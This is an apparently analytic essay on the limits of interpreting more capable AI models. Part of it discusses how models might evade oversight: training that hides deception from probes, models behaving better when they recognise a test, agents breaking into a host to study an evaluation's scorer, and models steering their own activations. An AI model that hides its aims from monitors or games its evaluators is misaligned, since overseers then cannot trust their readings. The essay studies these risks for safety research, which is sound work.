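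One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians may be unable to picture one, but notation lets them work with it. They label each corner with four digits, each 0 or 1, which gives 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose labels differ in one digit, so four edges meet at each corner. Since each edge has two ends, there are 32 edges. By the same method, the 20 conditions become the corners of a 20-dimensional cube. The odd-number rule colours those corners like a chessboard, so neighbouring corners always have different colours.

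Someone who cannot imagine 20 dimensions can still get a feel for the rule from the chessboard. Boudry and colleagues think metaphors also help people build intuition in physics. Students start from familiar waves and vectors, and with practice they develop real intuitions about quantum mechanics, so an expert may sense that a result is wrong before calculating it. Notation and metaphor can therefore help people develop intuition as well as store an explanation.

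Boudry and colleagues argue that, because people can keep combining such tools in new ways, anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond human understanding must show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring people closer to a solution. They imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting 40,000 years ago and concluding from human biology that people would never understand curved space-time. The visitors would have been wrong, although human biology has changed little since.

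The possibility of better tools is a strong answer to anyone who says we can never understand a more capable model, but a developer who wants to rely on a scan of one must show that the scan works now. Boudry and colleagues themselves expect people to reach the limits of knowledge gradually, as if sinking into a swamp rather than hitting a wall, with each advance taking more effort than the last. They also accept that one day nobody may be able to grasp certain theories. A gradual slowdown can reassure a philosopher arguing about the ultimate reach of science, but it may be as bad as a hard limit for people who must decide whether to release a model next month.

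In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a bolder claim in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. If they lack something else, he says, Rees must be claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *David Deutsch*, that the human brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people can extend both to match any other entity.

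In principle, a person with enough paper could run a language model by hand. If the model uses a trillion weights for each word, and the person does one multiplication every ten seconds without sleeping, the next word would take about 317,000 years. Calculating faster would shorten the wait, but the person would still learn only which word came next, not why. A commenter in the online discussion similarly points out that a kindergarten child can learn to manipulate logical symbols without knowing what the exercise is for.

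Deutsch distinguishes the ability to compute anything from the ability to explain anything, and he believes that people have both. His argument for the second relies on the choice he offers Rees, which leaves out McGinn's position. McGinn holds that human minds can be unable to understand a theory that other minds can understand, even when nothing about its subject is supernatural. Deutsch answers that any special hardware in those other minds must be a kind of computer, so people could add it to their own brains.

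The commenter with the kindergarten example accepts that a slowly augmented human might come to understand anything, but doubts that this person could explain what they had learned to their earlier self. The first people who have to judge a more capable AI system will probably be in the position of that earlier self.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Deutsch for their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, provided the intelligence belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume people with plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids, so their conjecture already allows for tools. They don't argue for either version, and they leave it to others to define the class. Until someone does, nobody can tell whether a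 given AI system belongs to it, and a more capable mind is the most likely to fall outside it.

Even if the weak version is true, it may not be enough to find a hidden aim. A person might understand 99 per cent of a model's important behaviour and still miss the aim, because it affects only the other 1 per cent.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

Unlike a lens, notation can close a cognitive gap by making an idea compact enough to think with. Even Schwartz, who is pessimistic about understanding AI, says that good notation in physics is "of incalculable value". One of his examples is Einstein's summation convention, which lets a physicist write aᵢbᵢ for a sum such as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃. Someone must have the idea first, but once it is written down, many more people can use it.

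Computers make up for limited capacity and can also help people find explanations. A program that tested thousands of simple rules against the million-row table would soon find the odd-number rule, if that rule was among them. The person who read the result would then understand the machine. But if the rule used an unfamiliar concept, the program might find it without helping the user understand the machine.

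Proof checkers are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. One checks proofs in Lean, a formal language that both mathematicians and AI systems can write, and applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

Once a proof checker accepts an AI system's proof, a mathematician can be confident, without reading the proof, that the theorem follows from its assumptions. The mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, which requires understanding the theorem but not the proof. The check does not show whether people can understand the proof.

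The 20-condition machine shows why. Suppose we want to prove that changing any one condition always changes the answer. A computer could check all 10,485,760 pairs of neighbouring cases and confirm that the answers differ. Or a person could point out that changing one condition raises or lowers the number of true conditions by one, which always switches it between odd and even. A proof checker would accept both proofs, but only the shorter one explains why the answer changes.

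People often use things they cannot explain. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), points out that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. He is writing about discoveries that AI systems will make, not about the inside of a network, and he fears that people will be unable to use discoveries they cannot interpret. But metformin went through animal studies and clinical trials, and its makers could measure whether it lowered blood sugar. Users of the proof checker Lean likewise have an exact statement to test. Nobody has yet found an equally exact way to state that an AI model will not deceive its users, so proof checkers cannot yet replace an understanding of the model.

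### When AI assistants do the interpreting

Hubinger proposes a different kind of help in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah expected interpretability to get harder somewhere past human level. Hubinger suspects this would happen only because a human was doing the interpreting. With an "amplified overseer", typically a person with AI assistants, he thinks interpretability might keep improving, or at least level off. The person might split a hard question into parts and give each to a different assistant. Hubinger presents the idea as plausible and does not argue for it at length.

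AI assistants would add capacity. Patel and colleagues have used a language model to label the features in attribution graphs, and a thousand assistants could read more of a network than any human team. They could also suggest explanations that people had missed, such as "an odd number are true". They might teach a person a new concept, but if the person couldn't learn it, they could offer only a verdict, such as that the model was safe to release.

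Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to a prophecy from an oracle. The listener cannot judge its content and can only go by something like the oracle's track record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability to give people reasons they can examine for themselves. An overseer who accepts an assistant's verdict without understanding it is in the same position as the oracle's listener.

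The overseer must trust the assistant more when people can't test its claims. Some claims are easy to test even if they were hard to discover. If an assistant reports that certain features stand for Texas, researchers can swap them for California's, as Anthropic did, and see whether the model names a different capital. A report that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder to test.

Suppose the 20-condition machine follows the odd-number rule in every case except one, and the assistant reports that the machine follows the rule. Someone who tries 1,000 cases at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the exception. A computer could check every case, since there are only about a million. With 100 conditions, however, a computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years, and the number of possible prompts of a few dozen words is far larger than the number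 of cases it would have to check.

Researchers could ask the assistant for a formal proof that the machine never departs from the rule. If the proof passed the checker, they would need to trust only the checker and the wording of the theorem, not the assistant. This works for the odd-number rule because researchers can state it exactly. For claims that nobody can state exactly, such as that a model is honest, the overseer would still have to rely on the assistant's judgement.

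People must also check any AI assistant they use to study the model. An assistant as capable as the model would have a better chance of understanding it but would be just as hard for people to inspect, while one simple enough for people to understand might miss something important. People could inspect a slightly more capable assistant themselves, use it to inspect the next one, and so on, but mistakes could accumulate. If each inspection had a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row were all right would be only about 60 per cent. In practice, the inspections might not be independent, because assistants with similar training could miss the same things, and then a second opinion would add little.

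The person's contribution may also shrink as the assistants improve. Carter recalls a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself to play so well that, in Carter's view, a human partner added nothing. People can still judge a chess program by whether it wins, but an overseer who can no longer follow an assistant's analysis of another model may have no result to judge the analysis by until that model is in use.

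## What changes when the thing studied can model its observer?

So far, the obstacles have come from people's limits and the size of what they study. A more capable mind might add another by taking account of the people studying it. Microbes have no beliefs about the biologists who study them, so the history of the microscope offers little guidance here.

### Nature plays fair

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener pictured the disorder that scientists struggle against as a devil, and asked which of two devils it was. The Augustinian devil is only a measure of human weakness. Scientists may need all their ability to uncover it, but it doesn't then change its ways to confuse them. The Manichaean devil is a real opponent that keeps its policy secret, bluffs, and switches to a new policy when people begin to discover the old one.

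Wiener believed that physicists face only the Augustinian devil. He quoted Einstein's remark that "God may be subtle, but he isn't plain mean", and took it to mean that the rules of nature never change in response to a discovery. A physicist can therefore take as long as an experiment needs and succeed on one good day. Wiener contrasted this with chess, where a player who is careless once may lose to an alert opponent.

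Anthropic's interpretability researchers needed only one well-designed experiment to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represents "Texas" before answering "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. But a team that declares a model free of hidden aims must rule them out everywhere, and if the model works against the team, any hidden aim is most likely to be wherever nobody looked. Norbert Wiener wrote that scientists are easy for dishonest people to fool because they are used to an honourable opponent.

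He did not recommend general suspicion, though. A physicist who behaved like a detective would spend most of the time guarding against tricks that nobody was playing. So would interpretability researchers who treated every reading as deceptive when the models were not trying to deceive them.

Wiener also admitted that living nature does not always play fair. He wrote that the symptoms of hysteria often play to an audience, frequently without the patient intending it. Germs mutate, as if on purpose, just when doctors seem to have beaten a disease. Neither the patient nor the germ plans the way a poker player does, and today's AI systems may have more in common with them than with either devil.

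### Microbes, quarks and children

The philosopher Ian Hacking drew a similar distinction in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), calling a classification "interactive" if it can affect the things it classifies and "indifferent" if it cannot. "Hyperactive" is an interactive classification. Schools once put children with that label in classrooms with bare walls, curtained windows and a teacher in a plain black dress. Such treatment may change the children, and experts may then have to revise what they believe about hyperactivity. Hacking called this the looping effect, and in "Making Up People", published in the *London Review of Books*, he described the people being classified as "moving targets".

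"Quark" is an indifferent kind, because calling something a quark makes no difference to it. So is "plutonium", even though people made nearly all the plutonium there is and it can kill them. Things of an indifferent kind can be dangerous, but they don't respond to what people think of them.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas objected that microbes do respond. Doctors classify some as harmful and attack them with drugs, resistant strains evolve, and doctors must then change their ideas. Hacking agreed that microbes interact with people, but "not because they know what they are doing." He left intelligent machines for later, saying that people would renegotiate their concepts when the time came.

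In *Interactive Kinds*, Khalidi (2010) argued that a looping effect does not require awareness. His main example is the dog. People picked out the tamer wolves and bred from them for generations, until the animals were so different that they needed new names, such as "golden retriever". The wolves did not have to understand what people were doing. Khalidi thinks awareness mostly speeds up the effect, because a person who knows what others are doing can react within a lifetime, while a species may need many generations.

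Allen (2021), in *Kinds behaving badly*, accepts that looping effects occur outside human life but thinks that awareness does more than speed them up. People who know how others classify them can fake a property they lack or hide one they have, whereas a bacterium that becomes resistant has really changed.

This difference matters for interpretability because a faked reading is worse than an outdated one. But a false appearance can arise without pretence. For centuries, rice farmers have pulled up the weeds they could tell apart from rice, and barnyard grass, a common weed, has come to look so much like rice that farmers often leave it in the field. Allen could rightly reply that the grass isn't faking anything, but its appearance still misleads them.

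People can react to a classification without making it unreliable. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, criticizes Hacking for concluding that nobody can classify people reliably just because they react to being classified. A diagnosis of depression may change how a patient feels and acts, but psychiatrists need to revise the concept only if many patients change in the same way. Some conditions also have a stable biological basis. Infants with the inherited disorder PKU, for example, benefit from a special diet whatever anybody thinks of the label.

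Tsou's point is a reason to ask which readings would change if a model reacted to being studied. A model that responds to signs of a test probably represents Texas with the same features whether or not it sees those signs, because it gains nothing by hiding them. Readings about honesty or hidden aims are more likely to be affected.

### The horse that read its examiners

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so trickery seemed unlikely.

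The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle by varying what the questioner knew. Hans tapped out the number on a card correctly 98 per cent of the time when the questioner had seen the card, and 8 per cent when the questioner had not. Pfungst then watched the questioners and saw that they leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without realising it, when the count reached the right number. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping himself by making these movements on purpose.

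Hans got food for correct answers, and he had learned which movements came before the food. He did not need to know he was being tested or want to fool anybody. The taps carried information about the questioner's posture rather than the horse's arithmetic.

Hans falls between Hacking's examples of microbes and children. He responded to individual observers in real time but had no idea what they were trying to find out. A language model could likewise pick up on clues in a prompt without aiming to mislead its examiners. Pfungst's remedy was to separate the clue from the correct answer, and interpretability researchers can often do the same.

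An AI system could become sensitive to its observers if training rewards interpretability readings that look good, if it recognizes when it is being tested, or if it can access its own internal states.

### When training rewards the reading

If developers have a tool that scores how deceptive a model's activations look, and they train the model to keep that score low, training can make the model less deceptive, or it can move the signs of deception somewhere the tool doesn't measure. Both changes lower the score, so training doesn't favor the honest one, and the signs can move without the model being aware of anything.

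Training could hide a representation from a probe even in the imaginary three-neuron network from the first section. Inputs about cats produced average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35. A simple probe multiplies each new activation by the matching average and adds up the results, so the usual cat pattern scores 0.8² + 0.35², or about 0.76. If training penalised high scores, the network might stop recognising cats, or it might come to represent them with its second neuron, which the probe multiplies by zero. An activation of 0.9 there would add nothing to the score, but the rest of the network could use it just as well.

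A real network has thousands of neurons in each layer, so a given probe would miss far more patterns. Researchers have shown in deliberate experiments that training of this kind can stop a monitor from flagging the behaviour it was meant to catch, even though the behaviour continues.

This also affects Amodei's plan to scan a model, treat the problems and scan it again. Imagine 100 versions of a model, of which 20 have a hidden aim, and a scan that detects 18 of those 20 and never raises a false alarm. If the developers discard the 18, they keep 82 versions, of which 2, or about 2.4 per cent, have a hidden aim. Suppose they instead retrain the 18 until each passes, and this removes the aim from half of them but only its visible sign from the other half. All 100 versions now pass, but 11 have a hidden aim, and the same scanner detects none of them.

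The developers could protect themselves by keeping a second, different tool out of training. If it also detected 90 per cent of hidden aims, and the retraining hadn't made them harder for it to detect, it would catch about 10 of the 11. The developers would have to avoid retraining against the second tool too. Antibiotics of last resort likewise stay effective partly because doctors seldom use them.

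A model that acts on a piece of information must represent it somewhere. Hiding it from one probe doesn't hide it from all probes, and researchers can train a new one on the altered model. This works well for a concept like cats, since anyone can supply pictures of them, but it is harder for hidden aims because researchers may have no confirmed examples to train the probe on.

Drug resistance is a misleading comparison in one respect. Bacteria evolve while the patient is taking the drug, but a trained network's weights stay fixed while people study it. Recording the network's activations doesn't change its computation.

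Researchers can study a frozen copy of a model for years, as physicists study nature, and it will learn nothing from their progress. It therefore cannot behave like Wiener's Manichaean devil, which changes its policy when people begin to discover it. Any resistance to being studied must already be in the copy's weights from training.

Developers train new models on public text that includes papers about interpretability, so a later model may know a good deal about the tools used to study it. Ian Hacking described a similar "looping effect" in people, who change in response to how they are classified. Here the change happens between generations of models rather than during a childhood. No model can detect that somebody is recording its activations, but it can read the prompt, which may suggest that it is being studied.

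### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI studied evaluation awareness in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught two of OpenAI's models written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

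However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from better test recognition rather than better behaviour. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

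When a model recognises a test, the active features are still the ones it is using, and a tool may identify them perfectly. But the model may use different features outside the test. Similarly, a heart monitor can accurately measure the pulse of a patient who is nervous about seeing a doctor, and the doctor can still be wrong about the patient's pulse at home.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, the measured rate will be about 0.8 per cent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 99 per cent, the measured rate will be 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the true rate. So the error may stay small for a long time and then become serious as models approach perfect recognition.

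Apollo and OpenAI's 20.6 per cent figure describes one training run and can't be used directly in this calculation. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and may also suspect a test when the user is real.

Evaluation awareness has already affected what outside testers are willing to conclude. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes testing before release, reports that Apollo's early testing found no egregious misbehaviour but a high level of evaluation awareness in the model's statements. Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without considerable further work, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

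Interpretability offers one way to address this problem, because a model's picture of its observer must also be somewhere in its activations. Researchers looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, for patterns connected with fake or suspicious scenarios. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This suggests that the unaltered tests had made the model look better behaved than it was. Tools that read activations can therefore expose evaluation awareness, even though it can also distort their results.

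Being able to rerun and alter a model also helps researchers deal with its awareness of tests. They can delete a sentence such as "this looks like a test" from the model's output and have it continue from there. The model also keeps no memory between runs unless somebody gives it a record. Pfungst could control only what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, whereas AI researchers can alter the model itself.

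Developers can also avoid some artificial clues by replaying real conversations. If a test prompt is identical to a real one, no model can distinguish them, however capable it is, because the same computation runs in both cases. This works only for situations that have already come up, and developers also want to know what a model would do with an opportunity it has never had, such as a chance to copy itself to another company's computers. They have to invent those situations, and a more capable model might be better than its testers at spotting what they got wrong.

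A model might also look for information about its examiners. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

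METR's finding is evidence that agents can put a good deal of effort into investigating their examiner, which Clever Hans never did, though the finding rests on an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did. However, the scorer measured how well the agents completed a task, not what their activations were. An agent might try to learn how a scorer works only to get a higher score, not to hide anything from interpretability researchers.

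### When a model can notice its own states

Recording a model's activations doesn't affect the model, but many interpretability experiments also change the activations. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, they relied on the model to continue as if nothing had been changed. If a model could detect the swap, its answer might partly be a reaction to it.

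*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice such changes. In one case, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt to get a pattern for "all caps". He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern in only some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

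Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied at once that it noticed something, and connected it with loudness or shouting. The timing matters because the model had not yet written anything from which it could have guessed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. He stresses that the models still usually fail, and that other details in their answers may be invented.

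Another experiment shows that people can deceive a model about itself. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have judged its intention by consulting those earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered.

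Researchers have since repeated the basic result in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes trials with 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. With the main prompts, the model never claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected. An earlier version, not yet trained to act as an assistant, claimed to detect one in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and about 40 per cent of trials with one, so its claims were no better than guesses.

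In another model, with checkpoints available from each stage of training, the ability to detect interference first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The subject of the answers hardly mattered, and removing any one subject from the training data left the ability in place. So a model can learn to detect interference as a side effect of training unrelated to introspection.

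*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces how the detection works. Some features just after the point of injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". A model may therefore register a disturbance but still answer "no" because the disturbance is too weak to overcome this default. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports something similar in the model Qwen-32B. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers show signs of an injection even when the model denies one.

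The low success rates may understate what these models can do. When the researchers removed the pattern in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points, even on concepts absent from its training, without adding false alarms.

The altered model would still be a poor detector of real experiments if they were rare. If researchers interfered with one conversation in every 100, then at those rates the model would detect about 0.64 real interferences per 100 conversations and raise about 7.2 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. In most of the tests, the prompt told the model that somebody might inject a thought, a warning Claude did not get before researchers swapped Texas for California. When researchers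 left out the warning and just asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

It is also unclear whether the models recognise interference as interference. *Latent Introspection* discusses a study in which models that detected injections could not reliably distinguish them from matching changes to the prompt. They may detect only that something is out of place. Lindsey says he has not directly shown that the models represent facts about their own thoughts, which he considers necessary for real introspection.

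A model that could control its activations would be more worrying than one that could notice changes in them. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The activation pattern for the word was stronger when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to, but it was above its normal level in both cases. He got similar results when he offered a reward for thinking about the word. All the models he tested could control the pattern to some degree, whatever their capability.

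So a model can change what a probe measures in response to an instruction alone. This was a poor way to hide a thought in these tests, because trying not to think of aquariums still left a trace of them. A model that wanted to fool a tool would also have to know or guess which pattern the tool detects. Researchers can withhold that information, but a model trained on published research might guess some of it.

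There is no well-documented case of a model learning to hide from readings of its activations without being trained or instructed to. Models have developed evaluation awareness and some access to their own states without anyone intending it, and both might help a model hide. But in the known cases of hiding, researchers set out to produce it. That is some reason to follow Wiener's advice not to guard against tricks that nobody is playing, though a weaker one than it would be in physics, because a model that hid successfully would look just like one that wasn't hiding anything.

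### A subject that can explain itself

Unlike a microbe under a microscope, a subject that understands its observer can also help by correcting the observer's mistakes. *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should teach people about itself in conversation. The model would work out what the user already understands and use that to choose its explanations, as a good teacher does.

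If a model is cooperative, its ability to model its observer would be an advantage. A researcher who misread an attribution graph could ask the model about it, and the model might work out what the researcher had misunderstood. Similarly, Lindsey says that introspection might make models more transparent but might also help them deceive.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate, because the user's responses are part of the method. A user might feel enlightened only because the model is good at producing that feeling, just as Hans satisfied his questioners in Berlin without knowing the answers.

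Researchers could adapt Pfungst's remedy. After the lessons, they could ask the user to predict, without the model's help, what it will do in new cases, and compare those predictions with those of somebody who had no lessons. A user who does much better has learned something real about the model. But a deceptive model could pass this test by teaching accurately about everything except the one thing it was hiding, so researchers would also need readings that don't depend on the model's cooperation.

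Even an honest model can give people only the information it has about itself. Lindsey notes that language models can give a wrong account of how they do a calculation.

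## Could a more capable mind use concepts that no human can learn?

A model could describe its own workings accurately, and people might still not understand the description if it relied on concepts they didn't have. Often they could learn those concepts. But a more capable mind might also have some that no human could ever learn, and then people couldn't understand even an accurate reading of that mind.

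### What makes a concept alien

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the problem with two sets. C_M contains the concepts a machine can use, and C_H contains the concepts of the person trying to interpret it. If everything in C_M is also in C_H, the person already has every concept needed. Otherwise, the person has to learn the missing concepts or do without them.

Many of the concepts that a machine has and we lack may be learnable. In 1800 almost nobody had the concept of infrared radiation, but anyone who watched Herschel's thermometers could have picked up the basic idea in minutes. Physics students can learn the curved space-time of general relativity, though it takes them years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concept" for one that is effectively impossible to translate into human terms and that also matters to the machine's computation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is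 in effect the conjecture that such concepts are few or absent. If a model used an unlearnable concept only to forecast hailstorms, that concept would matter little to someone checking whether the model lies.

An alien concept is "impossible to translate" only in the sense that no person could grasp the translation. Researchers can write out any pattern in a network as a formula in its weights, and people understand addition and multiplication. But a formula with a billion terms may be no more helpful than the million-row table for the 20-condition machine. Alien concepts are hard to identify, because researchers who cannot make sense of a feature may not have found the right description yet.

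Many writers also use "alien" more loosely, for any concept that people don't already have. Some of their disagreements shrink once the intended meaning is clear.

### Could anybody recognise an untranslatable concept?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of an untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. Anyone who claims that a creature thinks this way needs a reason to believe that its noises are a language, and the best reason would be that it uses them to say true things. But Davidson thought that we can't understand truth in another language without translating that language into our own. We know what would make "Schnee ist weiss" true because we can translate it as "snow is white". If we can't translate anything the creature utters, we have no grounds for calling its noises a language.

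Davidson also considered a language that we can translate only in part. To work out what strangers mean, an interpreter has to assume that they agree with us about most things. Given that assumption, the interpreter can explain an odd remark by either an unfamiliar concept or an unusual belief, and Davidson thought nothing would settle which explanation was correct.

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. If everyone in the world were like that, someone who speculated that some truths were beyond them all would be right, yet Davidson's argument implies that the speculation would make no sense. Nagel saw no reason why humans could not be in the same position relative to some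 higher kind of mind.

In Nagel's example, we could translate everything the permanent nine-year-olds said, although they could not translate everything we said. A language model might likewise be fluent in human concepts and also have concepts that no human can learn, so a successful conversation with it doesn't rule them out. But the example shows only that such concepts are possible, not that any AI system has them.

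Davidson's argument applies less well to machines, because his interpreter has little to go on except what strangers say and do, while interpretability researchers can also look inside the network. If a chess program starts to lose when they suppress a pattern in its activations, the pattern contributes to its play, whether or not anybody can translate it. Davidson's point about partial translation holds up better. When a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, it might stand for an unfamiliar concept that covers both, or for a familiar one that the network applies badly.

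*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) applies the dispute to AI through an invented case. People in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why, so researchers give an AI system the community's medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else. The system finds a common factor and gives some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as examples of it. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. But it might fit none of the categories people use to explain deaths, and then the researchers would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for.

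Cappelen and Dever disagree with Davidson and argue that attempts at translation can fail. Researchers might see that a system sorts things intelligently but find that no human category matches how it sorts them. They might not even be able to start translating, because Davidson's method involves attributing beliefs and desires to the speaker, and an AI system may have none. Even a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" in fluent English might be using "high risk" for a category of its own.

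Cappelen and Dever nevertheless think that people could find ways to communicate with such a system. One way is to look for a human concept that does a similar job. On some views, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, yet a listener can match it with the description "I am in pain". Another is to adopt the system's category by introducing a word for whatever the system picks out. Doctors could then discuss the factor behind the early deaths without knowing what the patients and the birds had in common, though it is doubtful whether having this useful label would give them the concept.

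### Clearer up to human level, then stranger?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a graph of how Olah expected interpretability to change as models become more capable. The simplest models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to interpret. Somewhat better ones are harder, he thought, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. He had found InceptionV1, for example, easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected the improvement to continue until about human level, after which concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

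Olah had studied models on the rising part of this curve, but the final drop was a guess about systems that did not exist in 2019. His word "crisp" also gives some hope. A crisp concept has clear examples, and people can learn a lot from examples, so his graph leaves open whether people could learn the strange concepts past human level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that whatever was going on inside GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, was very likely so alien that it would not translate well into human thinking, even if people could see past the numbers. His claim was about an existing system, so later findings are relevant to it. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, are easy to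 translate into human terms. But the tools that found them tend to find features that people can label, and most of the attribution graphs gave researchers no satisfying insight. Those graphs could contain alien concepts, or familiar concepts combined in ways that are hard to follow.

The answer may depend on the subject. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, the writer doubts that a more capable system would form stranger concepts of everyday things. There may be no better way to recognise dogs, for example, than by the features that people use. But people have repeatedly replaced their concepts in physics and mathematics since the ancient Greeks, and the writer expects a more capable mind to continue doing so. New activities may also require new concepts. Nobody would need the concept of a pawn without chess, and an AI system may take up activities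 that people have never thought of.

This division is fairly good news for someone who wants to know what a model is trying to do. A model's plan to copy itself to another company's computers involves ordinary concepts such as computers, passwords and copying. The method might still depend on mathematics that no human knows, so an examiner could recognise the aim without understanding how the model meant to achieve it.

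John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has a more general reason to expect familiar concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, some concepts fit the world better than others, and very different minds will tend to find them. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but most of its effect on its surroundings depends on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any mind that wants to predict those effects does well to track these quantities rather than the molecules. In a 2021 introduction to his project, Wentworth separated the claim that the world can be summarised in this way from two others: that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same ones.

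Even if all three claims are true of minds like ours, a more capable mind might use details that people discard. It might also find good summaries of things people have never studied. The hypothesis is most convincing for things people have long practice predicting, which fits the contrast between dogs and exotic physics.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues offered evidence that AI models converge on similar representations. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they listed the other items that a model represented most similarly, then measured how much the lists from two models overlapped. Better language models had lists that overlapped more with those of the vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall was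 noise or a real difference.

Later tests of whether models develop similar representations have had mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues converted one text model's representations into another's without seeing any text represented by both, which would be surprising if the two had little in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity partly because of their size. After correcting for this, they found that most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although models still tended to agree about which items belong close together.

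These studies compare machines that people built and trained largely on human writing and photographs. Olah's graph also shows such machines agreeing more as they approach human level, so we cannot use the results to check his prediction about what happens beyond it. Machines could even converge on concepts that no human shares. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) accept that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow as models approached human performance, but they expect it to widen again once models surpass us. They add that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response, for reasons people can't yet follow.

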